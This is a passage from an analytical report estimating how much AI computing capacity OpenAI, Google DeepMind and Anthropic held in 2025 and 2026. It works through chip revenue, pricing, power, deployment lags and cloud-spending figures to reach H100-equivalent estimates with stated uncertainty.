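Contracts can take years to deliver chips, and some never do. In November 2026, ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reported a six-year deal for 457 MW of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave. OpenAI gets first access in the first half of 2027 and the full amount by early 2028. Counting all 457 MW in the year of signing would be more than a year too early. The Decoder also lists projects that stalled or were abandoned before April: an expansion in Texas, a site in Britain on hold because of energy costs, and one in Norway that OpenAI dropped. Meanwhile, new contracts are getting larger. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a single lease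 in August as large as the total announced in April.

OpenAI's posts of April and August 2026 give no total for the computing capacity it is running, so the January figure remains the last one for the whole company. The newest evidence, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (updated on 1 November 2026), covers a single site. It uses satellite and drone images, company statements and regulatory filings to put Abilene at 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100e, nearly 60% of the computing power that OpenAI had in total ten months earlier. This figure can't be scaled up to the whole fleet because nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the company's chips Abilene holds.

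Epoch AI cites outside projections that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Those for 2026 are not much more than half of the power OpenAI had under contract in April. Epoch AI thinks the projections and OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 point to another fourfold rise in H100e. If that happens at a steady rate, OpenAI's annual peak capacity for 2026 will be about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

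Better data may come from a stock-market filing or from published electricity use. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled one out this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's public filing contains no gigawatt figures, so OpenAI's may not either. OpenAI has also promised to publish the electricity and water use of its data centres, as *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026) reported in November. The promise is one of several commitments to communities where OpenAI builds and operates sites, so it may not cover buildings where the company only rents chips. The published figures would also measure consumption, not capacity. Dividing a site's yearly megawatt-hours by 8,760 hours gives its average draw, which, after a correction for PUE, sets a minimum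 for its peak IT power, though the peak could be much higher.

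## Google DeepMind: from chip production to one laboratory's share

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory inside Google that develops the Gemini models. "Google" here means all of Alphabet, its parent company. Alphabet doesn't publish how many AI chips it owns or how many of them DeepMind uses, and it hasn't released yearly gigawatt figures like OpenAI's. Epoch AI therefore uses chip sellers' reported revenue to estimate how many chips Google has bought, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates the share that DeepMind uses. The evidence is weaker in the later steps, and the last relies on little more than informed guesses.

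### NVIDIA chips: revenue divided by price

NVIDIA reports its revenue from data-centre computing hardware every quarter. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among the chip models and divides by an average price:

chips of type i = revenue × share of revenue from type i ÷ price of type i

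The shares come mostly from comments by NVIDIA's executives, who said, for instance, that Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The prices come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI uses ranges of $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper GPU in 2024 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200. The ranges are wide partly because NVIDIA sells some GPUs inside complete servers. According to one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server sells for 38% more than the GPUs alone.

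Figures from Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. If every Blackwell counts as a GB200, Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, about 7% less.

The Hopper estimate matches Huang's count closely partly because Epoch AI considered that count when it set chip prices. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hoppers, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but it assumes a higher price. According to its changelog (Epoch AI, 2026), in January 2026 it fixed a bug that had inflated prices, found that the model now produced more Hoppers than NVIDIA had disclosed, and raised the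 prices again. The Blackwell count is probably a fairer test, and the model's estimate of it is 15% too low.

NVIDIA doesn't disclose how much each customer buys, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates. NVIDIA has said repeatedly that the large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg's analysts put Alphabet's share of NVIDIA's total revenue at 7% in August 2024 and 5.6% in January 2025. Omdia, a market-research firm, estimated that Google bought 169,000 of NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, about a third as many as Microsoft. Those purchases would be about 6.3% of NVIDIA's revenue. Epoch AI settled on 7% of total revenue, equal to 8% of data-centre revenue. It raised the data-centre figure to about 9% for 2025 because it inferred from NVIDIA's statements that the cloud companies' combined share had grown.

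Large buyers also get more chips per dollar. If they pay a fraction d less than other customers and make up a fraction h of the market, they get (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. If h is one half and d is 5–10%, this factor is 1.03 to 1.06. With this adjustment, Google's estimated stock of NVIDIA chips at the end of 2025 is about 1.2 million H100e.

The 9% share could be wrong, because Google might have bought fewer NVIDIA chips as its own became plentiful. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely, since Google had reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks by January 2025, about 5% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for that year. Buyers cancelled or delayed some of those orders, but they presumably bought other NVIDIA chips too. A share of 15% is also unlikely, because it would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. Google's NVIDIA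 fleet grew by about 800,000 H100e in 2025, so a 5% share would make its total fleet, including TPUs, about 7% smaller, and a 15% share about 11% larger.

### TPUs: Broadcom's revenue and a guess at the product mix

TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's computing power. Google creates the outline design, and the chip company Broadcom completes it and orders production from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom, so its payments are part of Broadcom's published revenue.

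Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in its fiscal year 2025. Its executives have said that roughly 65% of that comes from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips, so customers spent about $13 billion on accelerators. Analysts attribute about 90% of this, or $12 billion, to Google. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure by assuming that Google's TPU spending grew in line with its total capital expenditure, and other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion. An error of more than about 10% in total spending seems unlikely.

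The price of a TPU is harder to estimate. Epoch AI adds up what each model costs to make: the processor itself, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the board and testing. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price that is left after production costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin at between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at a 65% margin, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower margin. In 2025, Broadcom's executives said the margin was below the company's average. They later rejected a suggestion that it was as low as 45–50% and said the AI business's margin would be roughly in line with that of Broadcom's other semiconductor business, which Epoch AI takes to mean about 60–65%.

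| TPU | Cost to Broadcom | Median price to Google | Main period of production in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 2023 and 2024 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 2024 and 2025 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | Late 2024 and 2025 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | From the second half of 2025 |

A semiconductor research firm's prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e are close to these medians. The firm gives $8,000 for the v7, while two other sources give $12,000 and $13,000. The v7 was a small part of Google's purchases in 2025, so the disagreement will matter more for estimates of 2026.

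The mix of models matters even more than the price of each. At the prices in the table, $1 billion buys either 83,000 v7 chips, which provide 194,000 H100e, or 167,000 v5p chips, which provide only 77,000 H100e even at the higher of the v5p's two 8-bit ratings. Google doesn't publish the mix. Epoch AI infers it from the dates when Google announced each model and from conversations with experts and analysts, who said that TPU production switches from one model to its successor much faster than NVIDIA's does.

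In response to this advice, Epoch AI's January 2026 revision moved some of the switches to different dates and slightly lowered Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and Google's estimated spending by 3%, but the estimated computing power rose by 36%. Epoch AI now puts Google's TPUs at 3.73 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.07 to 4.55 million. Dividing the median by 1.36 gives 2.7 million, which is below the interval, so the interval is too narrow if another round of expert comments could move the estimate as far as the last one did.

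Google's TPU fleet grew by about 2.8 million H100e in 2025 on spending of about $12 billion, or around $4,300 per H100e. The v7 costs about $5,150 per H100e and the v5p about $13,000, so most of the growth must have come from the v6e, and the result depends on that model.

A single disclosure by Google could confirm or overturn these estimates. When Amazon announced the number of its Trainium2 chips in February 2026, Epoch AI had to cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The earlier estimate was based on data-centre sites rather than revenue, so the size of that correction doesn't show how far off the TPU figure might be.

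### The owned fleet

Counting both kinds of chip, Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other owner, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Google's chips, H100e | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | 916,000 | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million |
| NVIDIA GPUs | 433,000 | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million |
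| Owned fleet | 1.36 million | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Operational fleet | 960,000 | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million |

The interval for the owned fleet assumes that errors in the TPU and NVIDIA estimates are independent. If both estimates were too high or too low together, the interval would be about 4.0 to 6.1 million. Epoch AI points out that the errors could also offset each other, since a company that buys more of one kind of chip may need less of the other.

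Alphabet's spending provides a loose check on these estimates. *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) gives capital expenditure of $91.4 billion for 2025. The vast majority went to technical infrastructure, and about 60% of that to servers, so Google spent at most about $55 billion on servers. The estimates above imply about $12 billion for TPUs and, at 9% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, around $18 billion for NVIDIA hardware. That leaves at most about $25 billion for ordinary servers and the other components of TPU servers. The chip estimates fit within this budget, but estimates a third higher would also fit.

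### How many of the chips were running

Epoch AI assumes the same deployment lag for Google as for OpenAI, between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one. With the median lag, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 are those Google had bought by about the end of September. Google's fleet grew 3.7-fold over the year, so at a steady growth rate it would have been 3.7^(−¼), or 72%, of its December size a quarter earlier. Epoch AI's median is 69%, presumably because its estimates show purchases speeding up late in the year.

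The lag therefore removes 31% of the owned fleet, or about 1.56 million H100e, which is almost as much as the final estimate for DeepMind. If the fleet had only doubled in 2025, a lag of one quarter would have removed 16%.

The evidence for a one-quarter lag is thin. Epoch AI acknowledges that detailed data are lacking and relies mainly on CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave told investors that its hardware began earning revenue about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it was installing chips within weeks of getting access to a finished building. Epoch AI therefore shortens the lag to 0.4 quarters, about five weeks, for the last quarter of 2025 in its separate estimate of CoreWeave's fleet, but uses about one quarter for Google on the same date. If Google had been as fast as CoreWeave, about 88% of its chips would have been running and DeepMind's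 share would come to about 2.0 million H100e.

There are reasons to think that Google put its chips into use quickly. At an investor conference in March 2026, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described a supply chain that tries to match chips to finished buildings so that stock doesn't sit in warehouses for months (Alphabet, 2026). Google also had more demand for computing than it could meet, which makes idle chips expensive. But Ashkenazi was describing an aim, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named power and land as limits on the company's capacity. Shortages of either can leave purchased chips unused.

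The GB200 delays of early 2025 show that a technical fault can hold up a whole generation of chips, but they probably had little effect on the share running in December. Both examples also concern NVIDIA hardware. Epoch AI cites no evidence on the lag for TPUs, which make up three quarters of the fleet.

Using one lag for every chip also introduces a small error. Suppose half of Google's chips start running immediately and the other half after two quarters. The average lag is still one quarter, but with steady growth 76% of the chips would be running instead of 72%, because the half that starts immediately includes chips from the large recent deliveries.

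### Dividing the fleet between Cloud, DeepMind and the rest

Google's operating chips serve its cloud business, which sells computing and software to other companies, and its own products and research. DeepMind's work falls on both sides. When a company pays to use Gemini through Google Cloud, the chips count as Cloud's, but they run a DeepMind model. The calculation is

DeepMind's share = c × a + (1 − c) × b

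where c is the share of Google's machine-learning computing that goes to Cloud, a is the part of Cloud's computing that runs DeepMind's models, and b is the part of the internal computing that belongs to DeepMind. Epoch AI's medians are 50%, 35% and 57%, which give 46%. Applied to the operational fleet, they divide it as follows:

| Use at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Cloud: Gemini for companies | 0.60 million |
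| Cloud: chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic, and other developers' models | 1.11 million |
| Internal: DeepMind's research and training, Gemini for consumers | 0.97 million |
| Internal: advertising, recommendations and all other uses | 0.74 million |

Only c is based on a statement by the company. According to the press report that Epoch AI cites for 2025, Google expected to give Cloud around half of its capacity, so the figure may describe a plan rather than the outcome. For 2026, Ashkenazi said "approximately half or just over half", but she didn't specify whether Google measures the split in chips, dollars, electricity or FLOP. The value of c has little effect on the result because a and b are fairly close. Raising c from 45% to 55% lowers DeepMind's share only from 47% to 45%.

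Epoch AI estimates *a* by comparing Google with its competitors. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, ranks Google third in sales of AI models to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference at the end of 2025, so Google's business customers should have needed less than that. Since Cloud's half of the operational fleet is 1.7 million H100e, *a* is unlikely to exceed 60%, and Epoch AI's range is 20–60%. This reasoning depends on Google needing about as much computing per dollar of sales as its competitors do.

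Usage figures don't narrow the range much. Alphabet said that in late 2025 customers were processing over 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute through direct access to its models. It also said it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during the year, so a token in December probably took much less computing than one in January.

The value of b is the least certain, with Epoch AI giving a range of 40–80%. Google has strong financial reasons to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with a high value. The main argument for a low value is that Google has many other uses for its chips. Meta uses a large part of its AI computing to choose advertisements and posts, and Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's. Google also runs translation, maps and self-driving cars.

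Combining all the uncertainties gives an estimate of 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Google gave no Cloud split for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind had 25–75% of the fleet, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". That assumption gives an estimate of 420,000 H100e (214,000 to 775,000).

If DeepMind's fleet grew exponentially between those dates, it averaged 876,000 H100e in 2025, for an annual peak capacity of 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The low ends of the two intervals give 3.2 × 10²⁸ and the high ends 9.3 × 10²⁸. The estimate for OpenAI, 5.6 × 10²⁸, is practically the same, and the intervals are much too wide to tell which developer had more. Multiplying the peak throughput of the fleet Google owned in December by the seconds in a year would give 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost six times DeepMind's estimated capacity.

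### Two tests of the guess

Alphabet reports an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as primarily shared AI research and development. The line also covers philanthropy and some legal and staff costs. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that AI research accounted for $15–20 billion a year at the late-2025 rate.

To convert this spending into chips, we need to know how much of it went to computing and what an H100e costs Google. OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion research budget on computing in 2025, or 42%. Google's costs are lower than a cloud customer's because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts them at under $1 per H100e-hour, or about $8,760 a year. If DeepMind also spent 42% on computing, it had 0.7 to 1.0 million H100e for research alone. If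 it spent half, the range is 0.9 to 1.1 million.

In the table above, DeepMind's research shares 0.97 million H100e with consumer Gemini, whose app had over 750 million monthly users. Research at the upper end of either range would leave no capacity for consumer Gemini. This test weakly suggests that b should be higher than 57%. If DeepMind spent just 30% of the money on computing, its research would need 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e, and the original figure would not need to change.

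SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that about 40% of all Google's computing went to DeepMind training, presumably including research. That would be 1.37 million H100e, or 80% of the half of Google's computing used internally. Only 0.34 million would remain for serving Gemini to consumers, advertising, YouTube's recommendations and everything else, which is hard to believe given Google's products. Epoch AI notes this conflict with the half-and-half split but doesn't resolve it.

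Either number could be wrong. Google may measure its split in dollars or electricity, so the internal half could account for more than half of the FLOP. Or SemiAnalysis may have meant 40% of the computing that Google keeps for itself. That would be 0.68 million H100e for research, leaving 0.29 million of DeepMind's internal share for consumers, and the two figures would no longer conflict. If SemiAnalysis is right as quoted, research and business customers would bring DeepMind's share to 57% of the fleet, or almost 2 million H100e, before counting consumers. Both tests therefore suggest a share at or above Epoch AI's median of 46%, though competing demands inside Google make a share far above it doubtful.

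### What counts as DeepMind's computing

Google searches now often return an answer written by Gemini above the usual links, in a feature called AI Overviews. A related feature, AI Mode, lets users continue the search as a conversation. Epoch AI counts running any model that DeepMind produced as DeepMind's computing, so it includes these answers. This makes the comparison with OpenAI fair, because OpenAI also uses its computing to answer the public's questions through ChatGPT.

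The boundary is harder to draw inside older products. On the same earnings call in February 2026, Alphabet's executives said that Gemini models help match advertisements to searches, with improvements arriving almost monthly for two years. If Gemini replaces an older advertising model, the work would move from "all other uses" to DeepMind under Epoch AI's definition, although the same chips would be doing the same job. Search is also becoming harder to divide. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of one search experience. DeepMind's measured share could therefore rise without any increase in the computing capacity available to its researchers.

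The relevant figure for research is the 0.7 to 1.0 million H100e from the test against expenses. In an emergency, Google could devote closer to 2.3 million H100e to AI, which counts every chip in operation except those that serve outside customers' own work. Ashkenazi said that Google moves its internal capacity, mostly TPUs, to where it is needed, so the division of capacity between the laboratory and the rest of the company is partly a management decision. Epoch AI's interval includes the 2.3 million, but the research-only range lies at or below its lower end. Epoch AI considers the interval wide enough to cover the uncertainty about definitions.

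### Alphabet's statements since then

Alphabet still publishes spending and usage figures without a chip count or a share for DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown and Eye-Watering AI* reported that Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company expected to spend $195–205 billion for the year, more than twice the 2025 total. Direct use of its models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

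The same results complicate the method for 2026. Cloud revenue rose by 103%, partly because Google had begun to sell TPUs outright, and the company was building inventory for those sales. Until then, a TPU that Broadcom sold to Google was almost certain to end up in Google's own fleet. Estimates now have to subtract the TPUs that Google resells or holds in stock, but Alphabet's results don't include that number. Google has also agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, so it could then use more computing capacity than its own fleet provides.

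## Anthropic, Amazon and Google: a mixed fleet with several partial clues

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes neither its chip count nor its electrical power. In 2025 it rented nearly all its capacity from Amazon and Google, using a mix of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates the size of this fleet from a rival's figure for Anthropic's power. Outsiders can compare this estimate with what is known about Amazon's data centres, press reports on Anthropic's cloud bills and, since October 2026, Anthropic's own accounts.

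### A rival's figure for Anthropic's power

In a leaked memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI claims 1.9 GW for itself on the same date, so Anthropic would have had about three quarters as much.

OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors' money, so it had a motive to choose a low number that would make its own lead in computing look larger. Even an honest estimate could be well off, because OpenAI presumably can't see Anthropic's contracts. It is also unclear whether the 1.4 GW refers to IT power or total power.

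Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's IT power at a median of 1.38 GW, close to OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. This allows for bias in OpenAI's figure without assuming its direction. The lower end covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant total power, since 1.4 GW divided by a PUE of 1.37 is 1.02 GW. At the upper end, Anthropic would have had as much power as OpenAI claims for itself. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's power by 20%, the true figure was 1.75 GW, which is still inside the range.

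### Converting the power of a mixed fleet

OpenAI's fleet consists almost entirely of NVIDIA chips, so NVIDIA's sales mix was enough to convert its megawatts into H100e. For Anthropic, Epoch AI splits the power between Trainium2 and everything else:

H100e = P × [s × e₁ + (1 − s) × e₂]

Here P is the IT power in megawatts, s is Trainium2's share of that power, e₁ is the number of H100e per megawatt of Trainium2, and e₂ is the corresponding number for NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs.

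A Trainium2 counts as 0.656 H100e and needs about 871 watts of IT power, which gives an e₁ of 754. The wattage is Epoch AI's estimate, because Amazon has not published the chip's power consumption. For the NVIDIA chips, Epoch AI assumes the same ratio of Hopper to Blackwell GPUs as in OpenAI's fleet and gets about 945 H100e per megawatt. For TPUs it gets 1,009, by adding to each chip's rated power the same proportion for other equipment as in an NVIDIA GB200 rack. The two values are 7% apart, so Epoch AI treats the NVIDIA chips and TPUs as one group and uses the midpoint, 977.

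The medians give the following fleet for the end of 2025:

| Chips | Share of power | IT power, MW | H100e per MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 52% | 716 | 754 | 540,000 |
| NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs | 48% | 661 | 977 | 646,000 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 1,377 | 861 | 1.19 million |

The full simulation has the same median, 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Uncertainty about the power, which comes from the memo, accounts for about 80% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, and uncertainty about the chips accounts for the rest.

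Trainium2's share of the power is a guess, but it has little effect on the result. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the median by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides 23% less computing than a megawatt of the other chips, and the change moves 60% of the power to Trainium2, so the loss is about 0.6 × 23%, or 14%.

The age of the NVIDIA chips and TPUs matters about as much. If all the non-Trainium power had gone to Hoppers, at 688 H100e per megawatt, the fleet would have been about 1.0 million H100e. This is an extreme case because Anthropic also rents TPUs.

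### Amazon's chips and Anthropic's use of them

The guess about Trainium2 is based mainly on Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built to supply Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) and over 600 MW of IT power at the end of 2025. Anthropic is probably its only user or by far the largest. Amazon also has a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst says this site contains Trainium chips for Anthropic too, which Epoch AI considers likely but less certain.

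The two sites together would give Anthropic about 670,000 H100e of Trainium2, and Indiana alone about 470,000. The table's estimate of 540,000 falls between these figures, but they don't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI chose Trainium2's share with Rainier in mind. Indiana alone would account for about 45% of the fleet's estimated power, and both sites for about 65%.

Rainier provides a lower bound that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Anthropic could use roughly 470,000 H100e in Indiana, not counting any TPUs or NVIDIA GPUs. To reach 1.19 million, it needed another 520,000 to 720,000 H100e from elsewhere. Google could have supplied much of this. Epoch AI's breakdown of Google's fleet leaves about 1.11 million H100e for outside customers and other developers' models. If all 646,000 H100e of Anthropic's non-Trainium capacity had come from Google, Anthropic would have used nearly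 60% of that 1.11 million. The actual share was probably lower, because Anthropic also rented NVIDIA chips from Amazon.

The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon announced in February 2026 are its whole fleet, and Anthropic was one customer among several, though the largest outside Amazon. The chips would probably have been divided roughly like this:

| Trainium2 chips | Number | Probable user |
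|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 700,000 | Anthropic |
| Mississippi, if it contains Trainium2 | 300,000 | Anthropic |
| Elsewhere | 400,000 | Amazon, its other customers and perhaps Anthropic |

All 1.4 million chips would draw about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW went to Trainium2, as Epoch AI supposes in a rough check, Anthropic used 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity. The site estimates imply 50% without Mississippi and a little over 70% with it. All of these shares are plausible for the largest customer, so the check would only have caught a large error. Anthropic's Trainium2 capacity also can't exceed Amazon's total of about 920,000 H100e. The limit for December would be slightly lower if some of those chips only started running in early 2026.

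### From spending to chips

No one has published a power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024. Epoch AI therefore estimates the fleet from what the company spent on renting chips:

H100e = annual spend ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

Renting one H100e at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year (8,760 hours), so $1 billion pays for a year's rental of about 57,000.

The difficult part is estimating the hourly price Anthropic paid for its chips. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper custom chips. But its reported spending on computing may include other services, which would raise the effective price of the chips. Epoch AI estimates $1.50 to $2.50 an hour for 2024, with a median of $1.95.

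Prices kept falling in 2025. In August, SemiAnalysis surveyed the cost of renting NVIDIA chips on three-year contracts. Dividing its prices by each chip's H100e value shows that computing cost about the same on old and new chips:

| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| H200 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| GB200 | $3.30 | $1.30 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | $1.57 |

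The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. As with OpenAI, Epoch AI uses the totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2024. If spending grew exponentially by a factor of 2.72 a year, the rate was

$2.5 billion × ln 2.72 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 2.72) ≈ $4.0 billion a year

Epoch AI thinks more of the growth came later in 2025, which lowers the median to $3.58 billion. Dividing by $1.95 per hour × 8,760 hours gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

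If Anthropic's fleet grew exponentially from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e during 2025, it averaged 564,000 H100e. That gives an annual peak capacity of 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 5.6 × 10²⁸ for OpenAI. Using the low ends of both year-end intervals gives 2.5 × 10²⁸ for Anthropic, and using the high ends gives 5.1 × 10²⁸. This range is probably too wide for a 90% interval, because the two year-end estimates are based on different evidence and are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

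### Anthropic's accounts as a check

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on the stock market. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), contains official figures for the cost of "compute and infrastructure". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, the company spent $2.33 billion on this in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026.

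The figure for the whole of 2025 was $7.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus. This is 7% more than the $6.8 billion The Information reported, well within the 20% error Epoch AI allowed for, and the category in the accounts may be broader than cloud bills. The press reports behind the 2024 estimate therefore look reasonably reliable, although this comparison tests only the 2025 figure.

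The accounts also show how spending changed during the year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that uses the amended prospectus of November, gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026. In Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the second quarter of 2026 comes to $5.6 billion. Subtraction supplies the other quarters:

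| Period | Cost, billions | Annual rate, billions |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 | $4.7 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.1 | $8.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.9 | $11.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 | $13.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 | $22 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 | $39 |

Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic records these costs as the computing becomes available, so they are a good measure of capacity in use. A contract for chips that arrive in 2028, for example, adds nothing to 2026 costs.

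Interpolating between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 gives a rate of about $12.6 billion a year on 31 December. At the surveyed prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, that would rent 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. This range is well within Epoch AI's interval but slightly below its median of 1.19 million, which would be right only if Anthropic paid an average of about $1.21 per H100e-hour.

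That price is possible if Anthropic got large discounts on Trainium2 and TPUs. If the 209,000 H100e from 2024 still cost $1.95, the capacity that Anthropic added in 2025 must have cost about $1.05, around 20% less than the cheapest NVIDIA chips in the survey. Without such discounts, the fleet was probably closer to 1.0 or 1.1 million H100e.

Interpolating between the 2024 total and the first half of 2025 gives a rate of $3.8 billion a year at the end of 2024, or a fleet of 222,000 H100e at the same price of $1.95 an hour. The official figures therefore barely change Epoch AI's earlier estimate.

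### Three quarters of the power for two fifths of the money

In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing but had about 75% as much power. To explain the difference, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's fleet may have grown late in the year, that its chips may have been cheaper or less power-efficient, or that the two sets of figures may follow different accounting rules.

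| Measure for 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at year-end, GW | 1.9 | 1.4 | 74% |
| Fleet at year-end, H100e | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Average fleet, H100e | 898,000 | 564,000 | 63% |
| Reported cloud spending, billions | $16.3 | $6.8 | 42% |
| Spending per H100e-hour | $2.07 | $1.38 | 66% |

Power efficiency explains little. The share falls from 74% to 68% partly because Trainium2 provides less computing per megawatt, and partly because Epoch AI adjusts OpenAI's power figure slightly upwards and Anthropic's slightly downwards. It falls further, to 63%, because Anthropic's faster growth (5.7-fold, compared with OpenAI's 4.5-fold) makes its average fleet smaller relative to its December fleet.

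A last-minute expansion could account for the rest, but Anthropic's quarterly costs don't show one. The last quarter made up 40% of its spending for the year, slightly less than the 43% expected if the fleet had grown exponentially at a constant price.

Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from price or accounting. With the $7.3 billion in Anthropic's accounts, its spending rises to 45% of OpenAI's and its price to $1.48 per H100e-hour, still almost 30% below OpenAI's. Older, more expensive contracts explain little of this, because chips from before 2025 made up similar shares of the two companies' average fleets, 43% for OpenAI and 37% for Anthropic. Custom chips are a better explanation, since SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPU v7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. However, few v7s were running in 2025, and it isn't known how much of the saving Amazon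 and Google pass on to Anthropic. OpenAI's bill may also cover services that Anthropic's doesn't.

The memo could have overstated Anthropic's power, but the site evidence limits by how much. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's price, its $7.3 billion would have rented an average of about 400,000 H100e over the year, which implies about 690,000 at year-end if growth was steady. Indiana and Mississippi alone would account for 670,000, leaving almost nothing for TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Even if the Mississippi site served someone else, only 220,000 would be left for them, so Anthropic almost certainly paid less than OpenAI for each unit of computing.

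### What the costs of 2026 imply

The second-quarter cost of $5.6 billion, or $22.4 billion a year, is the newest figure that the spending method can convert without much information about short-term contracts. The result is the average fleet between April and June 2026:

| Price per H100e-hour | Average fleet, H100e |
|---|---|
| $1.20 | 2.1 million |
| $1.50 | 1.7 million |
| $2.00 | 1.3 million |
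| $2.50 | 1.0 million |

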